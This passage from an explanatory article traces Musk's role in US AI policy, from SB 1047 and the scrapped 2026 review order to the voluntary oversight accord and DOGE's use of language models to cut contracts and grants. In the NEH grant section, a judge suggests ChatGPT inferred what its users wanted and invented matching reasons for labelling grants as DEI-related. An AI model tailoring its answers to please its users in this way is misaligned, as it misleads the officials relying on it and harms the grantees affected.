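# Elon Musk's influence on US AI policy in the second Trump administration

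## Musk's record on AI risk and his position in the administration

Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX and owner of the social network X, was one of President Donald Trump's closest advisers in the first months of Trump's second term. He also runs xAI, which competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to build the most capable AI models, and he had warned for a decade that AI could end in catastrophe. He could affect US AI policy through his personal access to the president and through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Trump set up on 20 January 2025 and that Musk led in public until 30 May. People who work on AI safety (preventing severe harm from advanced AI) still disagree about whether his closeness to Trump helped or hurt them.

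### A decade of warnings

In 2014 Musk told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI needed regulatory controls. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said, a line that Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) quoted just after the election. He compared AI developers to the man in horror stories who feels sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water. In December 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit, whose declared aim was to protect the world from a runaway superintelligence. He and Sam Altman were its co-chairs, according to the founding announcement republished by the Future of Life Institute (2015), and its backers pledged $1 billion. Musk left about three years later after falling out with the other founders. OpenAI says he wanted to build a competitor inside Tesla.

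In March 2023 Musk joined more than 1,100 people in signing an open letter that asked for a six-month halt to the development of more powerful AI systems (Kahn, 2023). On 12 July he announced xAI, whose stated mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe" (McBride, 2023). The timing suggests that he may have wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up, but he could also have sincerely preferred a pause and still wanted a company of his own if others were going to build the technology regardless.

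Musk warned about AI risk before the 2024 election and continued to do so, in more specific terms, after he joined the government. A week before the election, he told an investment conference in Riyadh by video that AI would most likely be great but that there was a 10% to 20% chance "that it goes bad". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI 'goes bad'*, noted that xAI was then reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion. ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations kept by a group that campaigns on AI risk, quotes him in February 2025 as speaking of a "20% chance of annihilation". In March 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about killer robots wiping out humanity, and he answered "20% likely, maybe 10%", within five to ten years.

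On 26 August 2024 he also posted that California should "probably" pass SB 1047, a bill on frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time). As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down and adopt a written safety protocol before training any model that used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It would have barred them from releasing such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as an attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked developers' compliance every year.

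Musk called endorsing California's AI safety bill "a tough call" that would upset some people, and it did put him at odds with much of his own industry. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, named the investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, among the opponents, and noted that the bill would probably also apply to xAI, which had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. The endorsement is better evidence of conviction than any of his speeches because it could have harmed his own interests. The evidence is imperfect, though, because the bill would have imposed the same duties on OpenAI, which he was suing at the time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

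### "Woke" AI and a commercial stake

At the same Riyadh event where he gave his estimate, Musk also complained that developers in the San Francisco Bay Area had built a "woke, nihilistic philosophy" into their models. He said he wanted AI to be "maximally truth-seeking". *Elon Musk warns Saudis of dangers of 'woke' AI* (2024), an AFP report in The Star, includes his favorite example, a model that supposedly rated misgendering the television personality Caitlyn Jenner as worse than nuclear war. Musk considers this a safety argument because a very powerful system with such values might act on them. In the same talk, he called over-regulation "the biggest impediment to progress" and gave it as a reason to vote for Trump, though his example was rocket launch permits, not AI.

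The two campaigns conflict in practice. Companies use much the same methods to stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a nuclear weapon as they do to stop it from producing slurs. They train the model to refuse, and they filter its output. Axios made this point in November 2024, when the Department of Energy was testing Anthropic's Claude models to make sure they wouldn't help anyone build a nuclear weapon. AI safety researchers consider such refusals a basic precaution. Musk and others on the right had been calling similar measures censorship, and he had promoted xAI and its chatbot, Grok, as the alternative.

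xAI also gave him money at stake in the rules. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and critic of Trump, wrote that Musk's ownership gave him a "serious conflict of interest" if he helped to set the federal rules that every American AI company would have to follow. (Hoffman was hardly neutral, having been one of OpenAI's founding donors.) Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's budget-cutter-in-chief role for Trump is a 'dangerous combination'*, went through the specifics. An adviser in Musk's position could steer government contracts to xAI or urge a crackdown on OpenAI and Anthropic. The Memphis cluster drew power with the approval of the Tennessee Valley Authority, whose board the president appoints, and the Environmental Protection Agency was reviewing whether the site's gas turbines had the permits they needed. These were opportunities, which Goldman's sources described before Musk had held any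 office, and not findings that he had used them.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the business became SpaceXAI on 6 July. In October, after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", Musk said that the company would become SpaceXSI but gave no date, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026).

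### Donor, adviser and public face of DOGE

Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024 and spent nearly $300 million on that year's election, most of it to help Trump win. In *The mystery of Elon Musk's future deepens as Tesla CEO speaks out*, Price (2025) describes him as a constant presence for much of the administration's first 100 days. He had a small office in the West Wing, often flew with Trump to Florida at weekends, and sometimes slept in the Lincoln Bedroom at the president's invitation.

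Trump first planned DOGE as an outside commission led by Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy. Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, told Goldman that this would have let both men keep their assets, because the law against officials handling matters that affect their own finances covers only government employees. The plan had changed by inauguration day, when Ramaswamy left. Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), put DOGE inside the government by renaming a White House technology unit, the United States Digital Service, as the United States DOGE Service. An administrator who reported to the White House chief of staff would run both the service and a temporary organization due to end on 4 July 2026.

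Two further clauses gave DOGE most of its reach. Every agency head had 30 days to set up a DOGE team of at least four people, chosen in consultation with the administrator. Agency heads also had to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems. The order did not change the agencies' legal powers, so on paper a DOGE team could advise a department to cut staff but could not dismiss anyone. The order does not mention Musk or AI.

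Musk became a special government employee, a status that lets a person work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping outside business interests. Conflict-of-interest law still applies to such employees.

Democratic state attorneys general then sued over Musk's power, which brought the question of who ran DOGE before a court. The Constitution requires Senate confirmation for the most senior officers of the government, and the Senate had never voted on Musk. On 17 February 2025 the White House responded with a sworn statement, *Declaration of Joshua Fisher*, from the director of the White House Office of Administration. Fisher (2025) stated that Musk worked for the White House Office as a senior adviser to the president and was neither DOGE's administrator nor one of its employees. According to Fisher, Musk had "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself"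 and could only advise Trump and pass on his directives. The Department of Justice relied on the statement to argue that Musk had no power over personnel decisions at individual agencies. On 18 February the judge declined to halt DOGE's work while the case went on (WFAE, 2025).

This did not match what the public had seen. Fowler (2025) reported for NPR that Musk habitually said "we" when discussing DOGE's actions. Ten weeks after the filing, he was still taking reporters' questions about DOGE's savings, staff and future. The Washington Examiner's *DOGE loses its bite as Elon Musk steps back from role* (2025) called him the "de facto head" and noted that the acting administrator, Amy Gleason, was reputed to be a figurehead. Many of DOGE's roughly 100 staff came from Musk's companies, and his top lieutenant there, Steve Davis, had worked for him since 2003.

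The filing is probably accurate about Musk's legal position, but the Examiner's account of his practical power is more persuasive because it describes him doing things that a mere adviser does not do. He threatened to fire federal workers who ignored an email asking for five things they had done that week, and he got his choice installed as head of the tax service. But Trump could overrule him and did. In early March, Trump told his Cabinet secretaries that they would decide whom to cut, and the new tax chief was soon out after the Treasury secretary objected. Musk signed no orders or rules, so a claim about his influence on AI policy has to rest on what he told Trump, what DOGE's people did inside an agency, or the accounts of others who were there.

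His standing with Trump changed several times:

- **30 April 2025:** Musk told reporters that he was cutting his DOGE work to one or two days a week.
- **30 May 2025:** He left the government, 130 days after the inauguration.
- **5 June 2025:** The two men fell out in public over Trump's tax and spending bill. Trump threatened the government contracts of Musk's companies, and in July Musk announced a rival political party.
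- **21 September 2025:** They shook hands at the memorial service for the activist Charlie Kirk, and in November Musk attended a White House dinner for the Saudi crown prince.
- **29 September 2026:** Musk attended a White House lunch on AI and was one of six technology leaders who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under this voluntary pledge, companies that build frontier models are to set up internal controls and outside audits.

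The Examiner found that by May 2025, DOGE staff were working through agency heads instead of around them. They claimed $170 billion in savings, a figure known to contain errors. Musk's original goal was $2 trillion. In November 2025, Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralized entity. Under its founding order, DOGE's temporary organization was due to close eight months later. Some of its staff had moved to other posts in the administration.

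### The federal AI policy he found

When Trump took office, federal oversight of frontier models rested mainly on an executive order that President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023 and on a small testing office in the Commerce Department. Congress had passed no law on the subject. Hetzner had remarked in August 2024 that this arrangement was fragile because a new president could undo an executive order without Congress. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day.

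The compulsory part of Biden's order was a reporting requirement based on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense (Federal Register, 2023). It applied to companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California's legislators later used, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These companies had to describe how they protected the training process and the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy could use to run the model. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behavior. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, this meant any tests they had run of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real events, or copy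 itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' location and computing power.

The reporting rules gave officials information they could not otherwise have demanded, but did not let them delay a release or order a fix, however bad the results. SB 1047 would have gone further by banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Musk therefore came to Washington having endorsed stricter rules than the federal ones Trump was about to scrap.

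The testing office was the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration launched in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Its job was to advance the science and practice of AI safety, and its remit ranged from national security to individual rights, according to *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) by the American National Standards Institute, a private standards body. The office was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026.

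The institute could not compel companies to show it new models, so it relied on their agreement. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to Enable Collaborative Research* (ANSI, 2024) describes memorandums that set up access to the two companies' major models before and after release. Companies could refuse to sign without breaking any rule, and those that signed could still release a model the testers disliked. The institute did have staff who knew how to test for dangerous abilities, and guidance that others could build on. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider that guidance when they wrote their safety protocols.

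## What Musk pushed for, and did not, in White House AI decisions

Other people wrote the AI orders that Trump signed in 2025. Musk's most visible fights that year were over OpenAI's data-center deals rather than safety rules, and he lost them. The two White House AI decisions that he may have changed both came in 2026, after he had left his government post, and the evidence for each comes mostly from anonymous sources.

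### The first orders and the AI team

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order. The Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024, a few days before Musk endorsed him. Musk's influence is therefore not needed to explain why Trump revoked the order on his first day. An adviser who wanted to keep the reporting rules would have had to talk the president out of a campaign pledge.

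The replacement, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, set no safety rules for AI companies. It told officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of American dominance in AI, and to write an action plan within 180 days. It also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The party platform had already accused Biden's order of imposing left-wing ideas on AI, so this wording is not clear evidence of Musk's influence, although it sounds like him. Trump assigned the plan to his science adviser, his AI and cryptocurrency adviser and his national security adviser, and gave Musk and DOGE no part in it.

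Trump had picked most of that team in December 2024. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, became science adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, who came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, became senior policy adviser on AI. Sacks had worked with Musk at PayPal, and Krishnan had worked with him at Twitter after Musk bought it in 2022.

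Those ties are weak evidence that Musk chose them. Trump had a separate reason to appoint Sacks, who had hosted a fundraiser for him in San Francisco a month before Musk endorsed him. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks officials' ties to industry, says Sacks used the job to reduce federal oversight of AI. It counted 449 AI investments in his financial disclosure. Even if Musk did help him get the post, Sacks then spent nearly two years arguing against the kind of rules Musk had endorsed in California.

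### OpenAI's data centers

The day after his inauguration, Trump stood beside Sam Altman at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers. Within hours, Musk posted that the companies didn't have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong. When reporters asked Trump whether the attack bothered him, he said no, adding that Musk hated one of the people in the deal. Musk's criticism had no visible effect on Trump's support for the project.

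The second dispute, over a data center in Abu Dhabi, was private. In May 2025 Musk and Altman were among the executives who toured the Gulf with Trump, while OpenAI was preparing to announce the large project with G42, an Emirati AI company. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 May, citing unnamed people, that Musk had warned G42 officials on a call that Trump would not approve the plan unless it included xAI. The White House reviewed the terms after Musk complained, then let the deal go ahead.

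If the Journal's sources are right, Musk used his closeness to the president as a threat in a business dispute, and the threat turned out to be empty. He could have made the security case against putting so many advanced chips in the Gulf, but the Journal reported that he demanded a share of the business.

### The Action Plan and state AI laws

By the time the White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, Musk had left the government and fallen out with Trump. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser, signed the plan. Most of it is about building faster, with lighter regulation and quicker permits for data centers. But it also recommends that the government test frontier models for national security risks and fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

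On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first is close to Musk's slogan for Grok. The drafters may have picked up the phrase because Musk had made it popular, but the shared wording doesn't show that he asked for the order.

Congress was meanwhile debating whether to bar states from regulating AI. The House put a ten-year ban into Trump's tax and spending bill, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Musk was attacking the same bill then, but he mainly cited its cost and the national debt, so his campaign against the bill isn't evidence that he opposed the ban. Trump returned to the subject in December with an executive order that threatened states over AI laws the administration considered too burdensome.

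Musk's quarrel with Trump was easing by the fall, but he still missed the main social event of the administration's AI policy, a White House dinner for technology leaders on 4 September. The guests included Altman, Tim Cook of Apple and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Musk said he had been invited, according to Crouse (2025) in *Trump Hosts Zuckerberg, Cook, More at White House Dinner*.

### The order Trump called off

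In spring 2026 Anthropic declined to release a model called Mythos to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The White House spent weeks drafting an order in response. Most of the draft concerned the government's own defenses, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), which describes a leaked copy. The draft included directives to secure federal networks, more hiring of cybersecurity staff, and a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

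The disputed part was Section 3, on government review of frontier models before their public release. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", a category that the National Security Agency (NSA) would define with classified tests. If it did, the developer could give the government and certain "trusted partners" access for up to 90 days before release to find and fix vulnerabilities. Participation was voluntary, and under Section 3(c) nothing in the section authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Several labs already let the Commerce Department's testing office examine their models before release, so the order would mostly have extended an existing practice.

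Sacks, who had given up his formal White House role by then, argued that a voluntary system could become mandatory in practice, because companies would feel they needed the government's approval. He also thought it could delay small updates and that a future president could abuse it. The officials who wrote the draft replied that ninety days was a maximum, minor updates would not have to wait, and a future president could write a new order anyway. *Silicon override*, a reprint of the Washington Post's report, gives both sides. The drafters had the stronger argument about the text, but Sacks mainly worried about how officials would use the system, which a disclaimer can't control.

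Trump was due to sign on the afternoon of Thursday 21 May. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already on planes. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Sacks's role is fairly well established. Earlier in the week, he had told the drafters that he could accept the order, though he wanted a shorter review period. *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP report carried by Gulf News, cites Politico as reporting that he then called Trump on Thursday morning, which surprised White House staff. The Post, Axios and Semafor also report that he opposed the order.

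Accounts of Musk's role differ, mainly over when he spoke to Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, before the order was cancelled. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* goes further, citing unnamed sources who credited the three men with persuading the White House to drop the plan and said that Musk and others had found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. OpenAI, by contrast, supported the order.

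The Post's report, *Silicon override* (2026), gives two slightly different accounts of how Trump decided not to sign the order. In the opening account, calls with Sacks and industry leaders, including Musk and Zuckerberg, helped persuade him. Three unnamed people told the paper that these leaders had warned him the review system could hold back AI development. Further down, one source gives a more exact sequence, in which Trump decided to postpone the signing after conversations with Sacks and other industry leaders. Musk, Zuckerberg and other executives talked to him by phone later that afternoon, and after those calls he told his staff that the order couldn't go ahead.

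On X, Musk called the Post's account "false". He wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only afterward.

Musk confirms the call but disputes its timing, and he doesn't give his own account of what he told the president. His denial contradicts Axios, which puts the conversation before the cancellation, but it is compatible with the Post's more exact sequence. Trump could have declined to sign, talked to Musk, and then told his staff that the order could not go forward. In that case Musk would not have caused the postponement, but he may have helped turn it into a firmer decision against the order.

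Musk's claim not to know the order's contents is plausible. Frazier and Rozenshtein list OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft as the invited companies, but not xAI. But Axios had published details of the order earlier that week, and Musk could have warned Trump about regulation in general without reading the order.

Trump also needed little persuading. One of Axios' sources said the main reason was that he "just hates regulation". Overall, there is good evidence that Sacks turned Trump against the draft and much weaker evidence that Musk did.

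Whatever Musk said on the phone, Trump signed a revised order within two weeks, on 2 June. It kept the system voluntary and again disclaimed any licensing requirement, but cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Sacks had asked for a shorter period, and technology companies had reportedly pushed for 14 days, so the change has an obvious explanation that doesn't involve Musk.

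The signed order let the NSA director decide which models to cover and allowed the tests behind that decision to stay secret. In August companies still didn't know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, and only a handful had been present when officials discussed the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

### Musk's own proposal, and the regulator he reportedly opposed

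In an interview that The Economist published on 23 July 2026, Musk said the leading AI companies should hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and each should give its rivals a week or two of early access to new models. "Competitors can keep each other honest," he said. He wanted the government to act only if one company flagged a problem and another failed to deal with it, because he thought officials who don't build frontier models would struggle to judge whether one was safe to release. He wanted the arrangement to start immediately.

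This is well short of the California bill he had backed two years earlier, but it goes further than what the industry was already doing. Most of the big labs share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but as Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, they don't show one another unreleased models. xAI is not a member of the Forum.

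Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already put forward a rival proposal for a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). FINRA is the private, member-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers. The idea became a draft executive order, which officials circulated within the administration before it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Zuckerberg raised concerns about it with Trump in a call in mid-August, Politico reported. The alternative under consideration was a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's, according to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*.

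The debate was still open on 2 September, when Axios published *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). On 17 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had each raised objections with Trump, and that the idea had then made no progress. The Hindustan Times reprinted the story as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

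The three men mainly argued that such a body would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also questioned how it would choose its members and operate, and preferred to keep the existing rules, according to a summary of the Journal's report by the Korean outlet iNews24 (2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had wanted more oversight. Sacks had been telling Trump to keep regulation to a minimum.

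The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, because a regulator that depends on the largest companies for money and expertise may well write rules that suit them. But xAI competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Musk had a large stake in being free to release models quickly. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) reports that SpaceX put $15.83 billion of its $18.37 billion in capital spending into AI computing in a single quarter of 2026. Musk's peer-review plan would also have given those three companies a say over each new model, though xAI would have had the same say over theirs.

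As evidence of Musk's influence, the Journal's report has the same weaknesses as the May accounts. Its sources are unnamed. Three executives and a presidential adviser were all pushing for the same outcome, so even if the report is accurate, it can't show that Trump would have approved the body if Musk had stayed out of it.

### "Dario is right"

On 12 September, five days before the Journal's story, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the pace at which they make their models more capable. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would match the commitment. Musk replied on X, "Dario is right." *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) quotes all three men.

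Musk made no commitment of his own in the post. A month earlier, he had told SpaceX's investors that he believed the company was building AI computing capacity faster than anyone else, and that it aimed to have power and cooling for 20 gigawatts of it by the end of 2027. In 2023, he had similarly signed the pause letter and then launched xAI.

Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying, "Whoever wins with AI wins." He acknowledged that guardrails were possible, but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

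Musk publicly backed slower AI development at around the time he was reportedly arguing in private against a body that could have enforced it. Duprey places the three executives' calls to Trump in the week before the Journal's report, which would be about when Musk endorsed the slowdown, while iNews24 spreads the conversations over several weeks. Musk's positions are consistent if his objection was to who would run the body. Trump turned down Musk's public request, but the outcome matched his reported private one, which also fit what Trump already believed.

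### The accord

After turning down both a slowdown and a new regulator, Trump settled on a pledge. The White House accord of 29 September asks companies that build frontier models for four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
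- A committee of independent board directors that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The text mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it sets no penalties or deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

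Musk signed the accord, along with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The regular meetings resemble what Musk had proposed in July, but the reporting attributes the accord mainly to Zuckerberg. He got the idea from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president the week before. He discussed it with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch at which the executives signed. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) draws this account from Semafor and Politico. Politico's five sources described Zuckerberg as the chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text.

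Microsoft and Amazon sent Nadella and Jeff Bezos to the lunch but did not sign. By 20 October the leading AI companies were building a national structure to govern themselves, according to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

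## DOGE's use of AI and its cuts to AI safety staff

DOGE staff used AI mainly to decide which contracts, grants and regulations to cut. They put them through commercial language models and used the answers to draw up lists. Most early press accounts relied on unnamed officials. Records that came out in 2026 confirmed several of those accounts and, in one case, showed that DOGE staff had made decisions the government had attributed to an agency head.

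### Contracts and spending

At the Education Department, DOGE staff fed an AI system records of the department's spending, including contracts, grants and travel expenses. The data included personal details of people who managed grants, according to *Elon Musk's DOGE is feeding sensitive federal data into AI*, a February 2025 Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald. The staff reached the software through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but the Post could not establish whose model they used. One source said the aim was to end every contract that was neither essential nor required by law. The review had already identified dozens. A department spokeswoman said the DOGE staff were federal employees with the right clearances and were doing nothing "inappropriate or nefarious".

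Much more is known about the tool DOGE built for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), because ProPublica obtained the code and published its findings in June 2025. Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, started work there on 17 March. He finished a first version on his second day, with AI writing some of the code. It worked in four steps:

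1. The program took the first 10,000 characters of a contract, about 2,500 words, and ignored the rest.
2. An older OpenAI model, which the VA already had under contract, pulled out basic details such as the contract's number and total value.
3. The model read the same opening pages again and judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. His instructions told it to spare direct patient care. It was to flag work that VA staff could do themselves, diversity programs, and a loosely defined group of "soft services".
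4. Lavingia gave VA employees the resulting list, with the munchable contracts at the top.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were available in public databases, so it was unnecessary to use the model to estimate them from the text.

The judgments in the third step were worse, because the model's instructions left out how a hospital works and which contracts the law requires. The model flagged internet service for VA offices as "multiple layers removed" from patient care. It failed to extract any details from another contract and labeled it munchable because nothing showed a link to patient care. That contract paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. ProPublica also found that when DOGE staff revised the instructions to correct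 past errors, the errors were always contracts the tool had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one such revision came from a colleague complaining that the script was not aggressive enough.

It is less clear how much harm the tool did. Lavingia said VA staff corrected the errors and that nobody canceled a contract without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA said its experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. It had canceled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica found at least two dozen of them on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The tool may not have caused those cancellations, since DOGE had been selecting VA contracts before Lavingia arrived. VA employees said they couldn't see who made the final decisions, which makes the assurance about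 human review hard to check. ProPublica later reported that two senators had asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

Lavingia wrote on his blog that he asked Musk in a meeting whether he could publish the code, and that Musk agreed.

### The humanities grants

The best evidence of how DOGE used AI comes from a lawsuit over the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship in history, literature and philosophy. In April 2025, more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million were terminated. The plaintiffs obtained emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, which the judge set out in detail on 7 May 2026 (McMahon, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

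NEH staff had already rated their grants for any connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox, one of two DOGE staff members in their twenties assigned to the agency, looked for more grants to cut among those the staff had rated as unconnected. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no and give a reason, in under 120 characters. He did this for 1,162 descriptions, according to exhibits posted by the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs (ACLS). Fox didn't define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the grant applications.

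ChatGPT's answer was yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes, a project that used special imaging to recover ancient Jewish texts, and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. McMahon suggested that the model might have inferred what its users wanted and produced reasons to match. The wording of the question alone may explain the results, because almost anything in the humanities relates "at all" to some group's identity or culture.

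Fox merged these answers with the NEH's ratings and gave the list to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, who didn't know that ChatGPT had produced any of it. McDonald objected to canceling projects when the stated reason showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the advice. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside the agency.

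McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Kornfield reports in *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* that the government had to rescind the letters but did not have to pay the money immediately.

The ruling weakens the official position that DOGE only advised agencies. It also gives reason to be careful with official denials about the other tools. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and called them the complete record. It produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered it to look again.

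The cuts are linked to Musk through Steve Davis, his longtime lieutenant and closest aide at DOGE, who hired Cavanaugh and was "effectively" Cavanaugh's manager. Fox had told McDonald that he was getting "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh testified that this was a tactic to hurry McDonald along and that the White House had applied no such pressure. The testimony does not connect the cuts to any instruction from Musk.

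### Federal workers' emails and messages

In January 2025, federal employees received an email headed "Fork in the Road", which invited them to resign by replying with the word "resign". DOGE staff at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, sorted the replies with Llama 2, an older Meta model that anyone can download. They ran it on local machines so that the replies would not be sent over the internet. Mezha's *DOGE used Meta AI instead of Grok to analyze government officials' letters* summarizes Wired's report of this.

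In the next round of emails, on 22 February, the personnel office told all federal workers to list five things they had done that week. *100 Days of DOGE* (Larkin, 2025) reports that three sources told NBC a language model would read the answers and judge whether each person's work was "mission critical". Musk denied this, saying that the emails were meant to check whether employees "had a pulse" and that a language model was not needed. ITC.ua noted that there is no evidence that DOGE used Llama 2 on these emails, although some employees suspected that it had reused the earlier code.

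Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported that Trump appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told managers that DOGE was using AI to search staff messages, including those on Microsoft Teams, for language hostile to Trump or Musk. It cited two people who knew of the warnings, and a third source at the agency had heard the same. Reuters could not confirm that any such system was running. The EPA replied that it was looking at AI to make its work more efficient but was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE, which did not address whether staff were being monitored. The warnings are fairly well sourced, and they could have silenced employees even if DOGE was not monitoring their messages.

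DOGE also gave a more ordinary tool, a chatbot called GSAi, to about 1,500 workers at the General Services Administration, which handles federal buildings and purchasing, after a trial with 150. Staff could use it to draft emails, summarize text and write code, but were instructed in a memo not to enter personal or nonpublic information. It ran on models from Anthropic and Meta. One employee called it "about as good as an intern" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot*). DOGE sped up the release, but Larkin notes that the agency told reporters work on the project had begun under Biden.

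Larkin also lists AutoRIF, a layoff-management program whose code DOGE staff were reportedly editing. The Defense Department wrote it more than 20 years ago, so it probably does not belong on a list of AI tools.

### Choosing regulations to repeal

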